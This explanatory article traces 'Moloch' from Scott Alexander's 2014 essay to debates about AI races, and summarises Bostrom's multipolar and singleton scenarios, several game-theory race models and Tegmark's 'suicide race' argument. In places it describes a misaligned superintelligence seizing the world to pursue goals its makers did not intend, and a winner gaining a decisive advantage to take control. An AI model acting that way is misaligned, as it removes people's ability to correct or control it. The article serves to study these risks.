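# Moloch and the AI race: how a metaphor for destructive competition came to describe AI development

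## What is Moloch, and how did it come to stand for AI races?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use "Moloch" to mean competition that leads everyone to sacrifice a value they share, though no one wants the result. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, gave the word this meaning in July 2014. He was a prominent member of the rationalists, a loose community that formed around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason more carefully than people usually do, and many came to think that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Rationalists and others who worry that AI companies, or the United States and China, are rushing toward machines that nobody can control often use "Moloch" to name whatever drives the rush.

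In the Hebrew Bible, Moloch is a foreign god to whom parents sacrifice children by fire, although some scholars think the word originally meant a type of sacrifice. In one scene of Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), a factory machine turns into Moloch and swallows its workers. Allen Ginsberg made Moloch the villain of the second part of "Howl" (1956), his long poem about the ruin of his friends. He asks what creature of cement and aluminum ate their brains and imagination, and answers by repeating the name Moloch, which he connects with machinery, money, prisons and armies.

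Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, read Ginsberg's poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everyone hates them. Many commentators take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism, which Alexander thought was a large part of it but a poor fit for the whole. He used the demon as a metaphor for a system whose outcome nobody chose, which leaves nobody to persuade. Picturing civilization as an agent is useful, he wrote, because it makes obvious how far civilization is from being one.

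In Alexander's general principle, several independent competitors are all trying to get more of something, which he calls X. A chance comes up to throw some other value they share "under the bus for improved X". Those who take the chance prosper, and those who refuse die out. Once everyone left has taken it, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they are all worse off in absolute terms. Then the next chance comes up. Alexander calls this situation a multipolar trap.

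He gives fourteen examples, from rats on an island to the US Congress. The eighth is arms races. By his figures, large countries spend between 5% and 30% of their budgets on defense. In peacetime the money goes to missiles that sit in silos, but a country that disarmed alone would risk invasion. The last four examples (education, science, corporate welfare and Congress) are milder because some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so it leads to waste rather than ruin.

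### The fish farmers and their filters

One example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each run by a different company. In clean water, each farm would earn $1,000 a month. But each farm's waste pollutes the lake enough to lower every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, everyone's profit is zero. Then someone invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs one and earns $700 a month.

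An owner called Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. He saves $300, loses $1 to his own waste, and earns $999. Everyone else drops to $699. His neighbors notice and start switching their filters off too.

| Farms with the filter off | Monthly profit with the filter on | Monthly profit with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
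| 1,000 | – | $0 |

An owner who switches off the filter gains $299, whatever the others do, and costs each of the other 999 owners a dollar. Once more than 300 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn less than the $700 they had when everyone filtered, but none of them can earn more by switching back on alone. Steve, now poorer himself, proposes a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signers earn $699, and the pact starts to break down.

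In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The lake is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and switching off a filter is defection. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. With these numbers, the lake's only Nash equilibrium is to have every filter off. A race to the bottom is the slide toward that equilibrium, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others have lowered theirs or may do so. The phrase usually describes governments that undercut each other's taxes and regulations to attract business. That is Alexander's tenth example, but he thinks the phrase also fits the previous nine.

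He also describes a trap with a different structure. In his example, a country has two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. All the citizens hate the rules but comply because they expect the others to enforce them. This is closer to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint is stable if each expects it. If all the citizens came to believe that the others were about to stop, they would stop too, and no one would have a reason to start again.

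So assurance can free the citizens, but it doesn't help the fish farmers. An owner who knows that the other 999 will keep their filters on still gains $299 by switching off. The farmers need something that changes the payoffs. A fine of $300 a month would be enough, since a lone polluter would then earn $699, against $700 for running the filter. Alexander thought governments could solve this sort of problem easily by combining an agreement with a means of enforcing it. But he used one name for both kinds of problem, and his readers have mostly done the same. LessWrong's *Moloch* page defines Moloch as a bad Nash equilibrium, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, sums up the fourteen examples as "bad equilibria". Calling an AI race Moloch's work therefore leaves open whether the racers need a reason to trust each other or enforcement that changes their payoffs.

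### What Alexander took from Bostrom

Alexander wrote the essay while he was reading *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University. The book is about what would follow if machines surpassed humans in practically every kind of thinking. On July 13, seventeen days before the Moloch essay, Alexander wrote that he was partway through the book and that something on page 173 had caught his attention. In that post, which survives as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he quotes Bostrom's description of a society full of economic and technological marvels but without a single conscious being, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children".

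Alexander had been arguing about a similar future with the economist Robin Hanson, who expects an economy of "ems", or digital emulations of human brains, but does not think it has to be so bad. Alexander thought that intense competition among minds able to edit themselves would eliminate anything unprofitable, including love, family, art and hobbies. In his passage, Bostrom added consciousness to the list.

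The page belongs to a chapter on what Bostrom calls a multipolar scenario, a world in which no single agent is in control after superintelligence arrives. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a LessWrong reading group's summary from January 2015, Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, governments regulate little, and property rights stay strong. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, which may be less than a human needs to live on. All income, now very large, goes to the owners of capital, so people who own capital become very rich and the rest depend on charity or redistribution. Bostrom compares the workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s.

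Population growth makes this worse. If each new mind receives a share of some common pool when it is created or copied, the kinds of mind that multiply fastest take over, and the population grows until resources run out. Bostrom (2009) had already made a version of this argument about people. He pointed to the Hutterites, a religious sect whose women have nine children on average, and concluded that if present conditions stayed frozen, Malthus would eventually turn out right. With software the same process need not take generations, because copying a program is much quicker than raising a child. Bostrom's solution is to make parents pay for their offspring from their own funds. But he also sees pressure on the minds themselves. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's next installment, reports his argument that artificial minds may lose consciousness and valuable experience if those are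 not the most effective means of earning a wage, which would leave an economy with nobody there to benefit.

In another part of *Superintelligence*, which deals with the years before any of this, Bostrom argues that a project that reaches superintelligence well ahead of the others may gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take control of the world. Coming second then looks very bad, so a developer who fears being overtaken has a reason to skip safety work that takes time. Its rivals can see this and have the same reason. In the worst case, no one can win while using a safety method that causes any delay. Even an imagined rival can create this pressure. Bostrom notes that the Allies hurried their atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany was close to having one. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had turned this worry into a small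 mathematical model in 2013, in "Racing to the Precipice".

People who use the word Moloch often conflate the AI race with the multipolar scenario, though the two lead to different futures. A race that ends in a decisive advantage leaves one winner and no competition to push down wages. In the multipolar scenario, nobody gains such an advantage. Even if each machine were safe in the ordinary sense, doing exactly what its owner wants, competition among the owners could still produce the empty Disneyland. Solving the technical problem of controlling an AI would remove most of the danger from the race but leave the multipolar problem roughly unchanged.

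Bostrom's possible remedy for the multipolar problem is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. It could be a dictator, a democratic world government or a single AI. Such an agency could stop arms races, limit the copying of minds and protect unprofitable things, because no competitor could punish it for the expense. But Bostrom did not treat a singleton as good in itself, since by definition nobody outside it could correct it if it went bad. The singleton that worried him most in the book arises by default, when the first superintelligence has goals that its makers did not intend and takes over to pursue them. He also allowed that people might deliberately aim for a multipolar outcome for the sake of safety.

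Alexander first asked why multipolar traps had not already destroyed everything. He found four restraints: spare resources, physical limits on what an owner can get out of a worker, the need for companies and politicians to please customers and voters to some extent, and coordination through laws, customs and institutions. He thought technology threatened all four. Minds that copy themselves would use up the spare resources, machines that never sleep would remove the physical limits, and a company that no longer needed human workers would no longer have to care what they want. He granted that technology could help people coordinate, but argued that a superintelligence would hold most of the world's power, so coordinating against it would be useless. Hanson later objected, in Overcoming Bias' *Earth*, that Alexander had no empirical or theoretical proof that competition would eventually take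 everything.

Alexander takes his solution directly from Bostrom. He wrote that the opposite of a trap is a garden, and that the only way to save human values for good is to install a "Gardener" over the whole universe, a superintelligence that optimizes for those values. Because a machine that can improve its own design may improve very fast, one such machine could get so far ahead that it permanently suppresses all competition. Alexander argued that this machine "can kill Moloch dead" if it shares human values.

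### How the word changed sides

On August 6, a week after the essay appeared, Armstrong (2014) wrote in *Moloch*, a LessWrong post, that the Future of Humanity Institute might start a research project on the idea, under some duller name such as "how to avoid stable value-losing civilization attractors". He was already arguing that competition need not destroy everything, and he used elections to explain why. A party that can win on appearance alone will drop substance altogether. But if it needs a minimum of both, because different voters demand different things, competition protects some of each. Which case applies has to be worked out for each contest.

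Armstrong's second reservation concerned information. Alexander had imagined coffee growers adopting a pesticide that poisons their unsuspecting customers. Armstrong replied that "our food is harming us" is an easy story to publicize and that technology tends to spread information. A reader countered that the American food industry had obtained laws against filming on farms. Armstrong reasonably answered that the companies had to coordinate to get those laws, so pure competition didn't fully explain that case either. He also thought that a little coordination might make some of the nightmare scenarios tolerable. For instance, he thought an economy of mindless workers would be no tragedy if nobody had destroyed a human to make them and humans owned the proceeds.

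The readers also asked whether the idea was new. One was surprised to find no academic name for a contest in which everyone makes a sacrifice and ends up in the same relative position. Another pointed to the economist Robert Frank's term "positional arms race", which describes, for example, universities that compete for rank through spending that mostly cancels out. Alexander therefore mainly contributed the name and the scale on which he applied the idea.

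Armstrong's post doesn't discuss the race to build AI, although he had co-written "Racing to the Precipice" only the year before. He wrote about elections, coffee and ems instead. Alexander's essay leaves the race out too. It covers arms races and the danger of a superintelligence that pursues some random goal, but he attributes that danger to our not being clever enough to direct the machine and doesn't mention builders who cut corners because they fear each other. Alexander comes closest to describing such a race in a passage about a society that walls itself off from harmful competition and refuses to research "strong AI", among other things. In his account, everyone outside the wall carries on and the society perishes anyway, perhaps in a catastrophe that began elsewhere. He also remarks that several competing entities improving themselves at once would leave us "super-doomed". That idea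 is close to a race between laboratories, but in 2014 he put his hopes in the people working on the problem and saw superintelligence as what would save us from Moloch.

Later writers applied the metaphor to AI development. LessWrong's Moloch page lists a 2021 post by Andrew Critch on "multipolar failure", a March 2023 question about whether splitting an AI laboratory in two, as in the founding of Anthropic, speeds up development and raises the risk, and a September 2025 piece on the "US-China AGI race" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Jakub Growiec's *The Apocalypse Is Near* (2025), which presents the coming of superintelligence as the threat, is filed under the same heading. A heading is weak evidence of what a writer meant, because readers can also add one. But the usage appears elsewhere too. In the spring of 2023, Arkimedz's blog post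 *Understanding Moloch* (2023) began from the physicist Max Tegmark's repeated use of the term on a podcast about slowing AI down. That November, the former poker player Liv Boeree explained "Molochian" competition to listeners of Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch* (2023), around the time LessWrong's users were sharing her talk on Moloch and AI. By October 2025 the word was in the title of a research paper, *Moloch's Bargain* by Batu El and James Zou, about language models that compete for audiences. The linguistics blog Language Log introduced the paper to its readers in *Moloch's bargain*.

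In Alexander's essay, a superintelligence with human values kills Moloch, but in later usage Moloch is the competition that drives people to build superintelligence before they know how to give it those values. The two claims are compatible, since a benevolent Gardener would still end all the traps if someone managed to make one. But Alexander's solution assumed a builder outside the competition, while in the later usage the builders are in a trap themselves and may sacrifice the care needed to make the Gardener benevolent.

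It also assumed that people would want the cure. Alexander himself raised the objection that with everything under one coordinator "you risk Stalin", while with no central authority you stay in every trap. He called this a hard tradeoff. He also spoke somewhat favorably of monarchy, arguing that a king has already won and has nothing to compete for, though actual kings have to compete constantly for the loyalty of generals and officials. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", points out that Alexander ends up favoring the single coordinator. Carlsmith equates Alexander's Gardener with Bostrom's singleton, and says Alexander is prepared to risk Stalin, "at least substantially", to get it.

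Carlsmith shares much of the fear that motivates taking the risk, and he does not claim that it is never worth taking, but he doubts some of the premises. He considers it an empirical question how badly goodness competes, even in the long run, and how well minds smarter than ours would coordinate without a ruler. His deeper worry is how the argument affects the people who accept it. People have long tried to take control for the general good, and political traditions such as checks and balances, individual rights and pluralism exist partly because of how those attempts went. These traditions are easy to overlook if one sees the world as agents with fixed goals competing for power. On that view, a misaligned AI that seizes the universe does what the Gardener's friends hoped to do, but with the wrong values.

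Carlsmith notes that someone who wants a mind with good values to control the world will tend to find that their own values are the closest match. If a single Gardener is the only way to escape destructive competition, then every group that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to race to install one first.

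## What do game-theory models of an AI race show?

Bostrom's argument about the fear of coming second leaves open how likely a disaster is and what would make one less likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already tried to answer both questions with a formal model in *Racing to the Precipice*. The Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report in October 2013, nine months before Alexander's essay, and the journal *AI & Society* printed it in 2016. The report describes a race to the bottom but never uses the word Moloch. Later modelers have mostly built on it or argued with it.

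### How "Racing to the Precipice" works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

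Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, while another has capability 0.6 and safety 0.2. The less capable team wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

A team that builds a safe AI gets a payoff of 1, and after a disaster everyone gets 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival succeeds. Enmity ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, a team can make up for almost any lack of capability by dropping all its precautions, but if µ is 10 it usually can't.

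The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With nothing to tell them apart, all the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find the equilibrium, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

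- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The cut therefore gains it εes/µ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium, the gain and loss from a small cut in safety are equal, so es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, cutting safety brings no net gain, and every team stays at total safety, s = 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, a team at total safety would gain ε from a small cut and lose ε/2, so both teams cut safety until s = 1/2.

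If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses a safety level of s = c/(en − e + 1), or total safety if that is more than 1. Strong teams are more careful because they will probably win anyway, so they have more to lose from extra risk.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

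Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall risk:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |

### Why information, enmity and rivals matter

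Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Teams that know nothing can't tell when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by skimping, because it would rarely win by being careful. With private information, though, a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With public information, the danger comes from the top two teams being close in capability, which can happen whether they are weak or strong. As µ grows, the risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ with public information but to 1/µⁿ with private information, so public information is the more dangerous of the two in the table's third row.

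Lower enmity can reverse that order. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, even a team with the highest possible capability chooses a safety level of only 2/3 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it does know, it chooses the maximum level of 1 whenever it leads by at least 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. So the risk of disaster is 5/12 with public information and 5/9 with private information.

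Halving enmity lowers the risk in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and sum up the advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also say two of their recommendations can conflict, since the secrecy that sometimes makes the race safer can hinder trust.

More rivals usually mean more danger. With no information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 1/2 to 4/5, because a team that expects to win only a fifth of the time loses less by making its own victory riskier. But with private information, extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field. This benefit is small, in a race that was already fairly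 safe, and at µ = 1 the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, supports the usual result with a newer model, in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

These numbers come from a very simple model. Each team sets its safety level once, so it can't respond when a rival cuts corners. There is no regulator, and the teams can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a possible way out of the equilibrium. All teams feel the same enmity toward each other and know exactly how much risk each cut adds. A team that wrongly thought its AI was safe would cut further than the formulas predict. The model also assumes that someone always builds the AI, so teams can choose how carefully to race but can't choose to stay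 out. The journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) added a condition to the abstract, which says the results point toward safer development if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

### Does knowing more really make a race more dangerous?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on a number, m, called decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the results match those of the 2013 model.

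Part of the 2013 finding holds however decisive the race is, because complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private information. But public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. When Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk for enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is safer below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters, a small cut in safety no longer guarantees victory over a close rival, so both states quickly become more careful. States that can see they are far behind also stop gambling. Even without luck the difference may be slight, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49.5% for both kinds of information at the same enmity and µ.

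The finding that still holds is the less useful of the two, because real developers know something about their own abilities and can't choose to forget it. They can often choose whether to reveal it, but whether they should depends on m, which is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in early research, when the route to success is unclear, and to rise as the route becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, for instance, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

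Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of the harm secrecy can do. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four. The researchers picked their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it, but this one does show a country racing hard to overcome a lead that didn't exist.

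Their model adds a danger that the 2013 report set aside, that the loser's experiments might also cause a disaster. Each state's own caution then protects it less, so both become less careful.

### When is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Enforcement can end a prisoner's dilemma, while trust between the players may be enough in a coordination game. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses nuclear weapons as its example of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Building them costs 1, and a country that builds alone takes 2 from its opponent. Building is better whatever the opponent does, but if both build, each loses 1. The only cost is the expense of building, which each country pays for itself, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both sides whichever of them caused it.

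Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that shared loss in a simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research institute RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

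Accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, it is a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable. To take some made-up numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating is then 16, and the payoffs for two values of c are:

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
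|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster country, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster country, 14 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When the cost c is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. When c is 30, it has no reason to accelerate if its rival is cautious, but it still has to if its rival accelerates. For both countries to stay cautious, the cost only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage of 80 that a country can expect to win by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree on these numbers. They argue that restraint also requires a way for each to verify what the other is doing, since a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

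In a version with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any of them, and until it does the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far off and steady development brings higher returns in the meantime, because a country that abandons restraint can then lose years of those returns. But in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, where rivals can sabotage each other, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible there once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

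### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a much bleaker result in a paper that he first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. David Tan, a finance researcher, considers two players who are close to being able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and each player loses D. Their expected payoffs are:

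- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player deploys once leading is better than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs, so the threshold for deploying, V = I/((1 − 2S)π), doesn't depend on D. The severity of the catastrophe therefore gives neither player a reason to let the other go first.

For example, if I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and S is 0, the players deploy once V passes 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only once V passes 37.5. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". (In Tegmark's "suicide race", by contrast, every competitor loses no matter who finishes first.) At V = 25, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 20, so each would rather lead. A worse catastrophe widens the region. If D doubles to 200, the upper threshold rises to 62.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

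Tan offers two remedies. The first is liability, which makes the deployer alone pay an extra penalty if the system is unsafe, so that the risk no longer cancels out. In the example, a penalty of 100 would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan recommends a penalty of 2D, or 200, which equals the two players' combined losses. That would raise the threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for both players together. Because nobody could collect the penalty after a global catastrophe, developers would have to post the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without a safety certificate. Tan admits that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would work better for accidents that people survive.

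The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower were guaranteed 40% of the value in this example, the players would also wait until V reached 62.5. With an equal split, the leader would pay the cost of deployment and gain no advantage, so neither player would rush.

Tan's calculation changes if a player thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. The size of the catastrophe then matters again, and a larger one gives that player more reason to race. If a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, going first seems to prevent an expected loss of 20, which is more than the cost of deployment. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may therefore have the strongest reason to race, which is Carlsmith's worry about the Gardener.

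### Why the models disagree

Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. Their results agree on what to do once a rival is racing. In the table above, a country whose rival accelerates does better by 16 if it accelerates too, whatever c is, because it loses c either way. They differ on whether the rival might hold back. Abraham and colleagues allow two cautious countries to avoid the shared cost. Tan compares leading only with following, although at V = 25 both players would be better off if neither deployed.

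Tan's cancellation assumes that someone is about to deploy and that waiting won't make the catastrophe less likely. He accepts that this assumption can fail. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years away from AGI, the leader could go back to weighing the full risk. But he expects trouble at the end of the race, when a player that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system.

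Two models from 2026 give each player more influence over the risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe cost more than winning is worth, which the 2013 model ruled out. Two states choose whether to race toward superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, or to pause. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

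- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, either a mutual pause or a mutual race is stable.
- Above about 8.9 times, a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

When one state is ahead, it may also pause while the weaker one keeps racing.

The last of the three results conflicts with Tan's, but it relies on a generous definition of a pause. In this model, a state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of building superintelligence before an equal rival that races, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. A state that actually halted development would have no such chance. Two of the paper's seven contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, but even they think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

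In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) avoid that problem by letting two companies change speed or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, both racing and a safe shared pace are equilibria. If it is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Because the danger depends on the leader's position, the leader can make both companies safer by slowing down, so the risk doesn't cancel out as it does in Tan's model.

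But in the middle range, a developer does worse by slowing down alone than by racing. In one example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. It would do better still if both slowed down, but it can't make that happen if its rival will race regardless.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, which is nearly the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 warning about information. If a company keeps a new model secret for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, each team makes a single choice, so it can use information about a rival only to decide whether a gamble is worthwhile. Companies that can respond to each other can also use the information to hold each other to a slower pace.

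## What did Max Tegmark mean by Moloch and a "suicide race"?

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that tries to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, eight days earlier. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

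The letter describes laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, can understand, predict or reliably control. It doesn't mention Moloch or explain why the laboratories are racing, but its proposals suit both kinds of trap in Alexander's essay. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers couldn't arrange one quickly. A verifiable pause would be enough for developers who would hold back as long as they trusted the others to do the same, but it would take a moratorium to stop those who would still gain by cheating.

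The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the six months to write shared safety rules for the most advanced systems. They didn't ask for a halt to all AI development. OpenAI had written that developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and the signatories replied that it was now time to do so.

### Why executives who want to stop keep going

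Tegmark explained what he meant in April 2023, in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The episode's page on the Lex Fridman Podcast site lists Alexander's essay among the works mentioned, so the word almost certainly came from there. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a transcript of part of the conversation, Tegmark says that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both acknowledged great risks and want to slow down once the technology gets scary. But he says they are stuck, because Moloch is "forcing them to go a little faster than they're comfortable with" through commercial pressure. He thought the same thing had already happened to social media, where no company could adopt a less "creepy" algorithm without losing revenue to the others.

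According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he also argued that shareholders can replace an executive who slows down, and that public pressure on the whole industry would give executives cover to stop together. The wording may not be Tegmark's, but he made the underlying point in 2023 on *Lever Time*, a podcast from the investigative news outlet The Lever. He said the company leaders he had met were good people who found the technology frightening, but they "can't stop alone" because other companies would crush them.

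In that interview, he also used the word more broadly. He described the monster as a "human machine hybrid", made up of corporations under commercial pressure and the AI they build. GPT-4 was just one part of it, he said, because it could only answer questions. He feared that the hybrid would need fewer and fewer humans, which is close to Bostrom's multipolar scenario. A coordinated pause might ease the race between laboratories, but it would do little about an economy that no longer needs people.

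### Six months without a pause

The laboratories didn't pause, and in September 2023 Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected them to because the competition was too intense. He said that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause, but that they were in a race to the bottom and "no company can pause alone".

He still counted the letter as a success. In an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said his main goal had been to let people discuss slowing down without fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and, in the Guardian interview, to the AI safety summit that the British government had scheduled for November. In May, hundreds of executives and academics also signed a statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk from AI on a par with pandemics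 and nuclear war.

The failure to pause fits Tegmark's account of Moloch, but the same thing would have happened if the executives had not wanted to stop. His evidence that they wanted to stop is what they told him in private, and an executive loses nothing by blaming competitors when talking to a campaigner. Companies' later public statements about slowing down are easier to check.

By September his proposal had also changed. He now wanted governments to set safety standards that companies must meet before going further, much as drug companies must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe. Agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause", he told the Guardian. Executives would then not need public pressure to justify pausing, because the law would apply to every company in the country, though not to companies abroad.

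### The suicide race argument

When people propose slowing down, Tegmark said on *Lever Time*, the most common answer is "But China", and he supposed that Chinese researchers hear the same about America. *Summary*, a listener's notes on the Fridman episode, records his reply that rushing to build unsafe AI "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race". He has used the line many times since, including to Euronews (2024) and, according to The Blaze's *MIT professor's 4 critical steps to stop AI from hijacking humanity*, on the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's program. The argument has four steps:

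1. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser.
2. Nobody yet knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so whoever builds one soon will lose control of it.
3. An AI that nobody controls is as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else.
4. So a country gains nothing by finishing first, and it has a selfish reason to stop whatever its rival intends.

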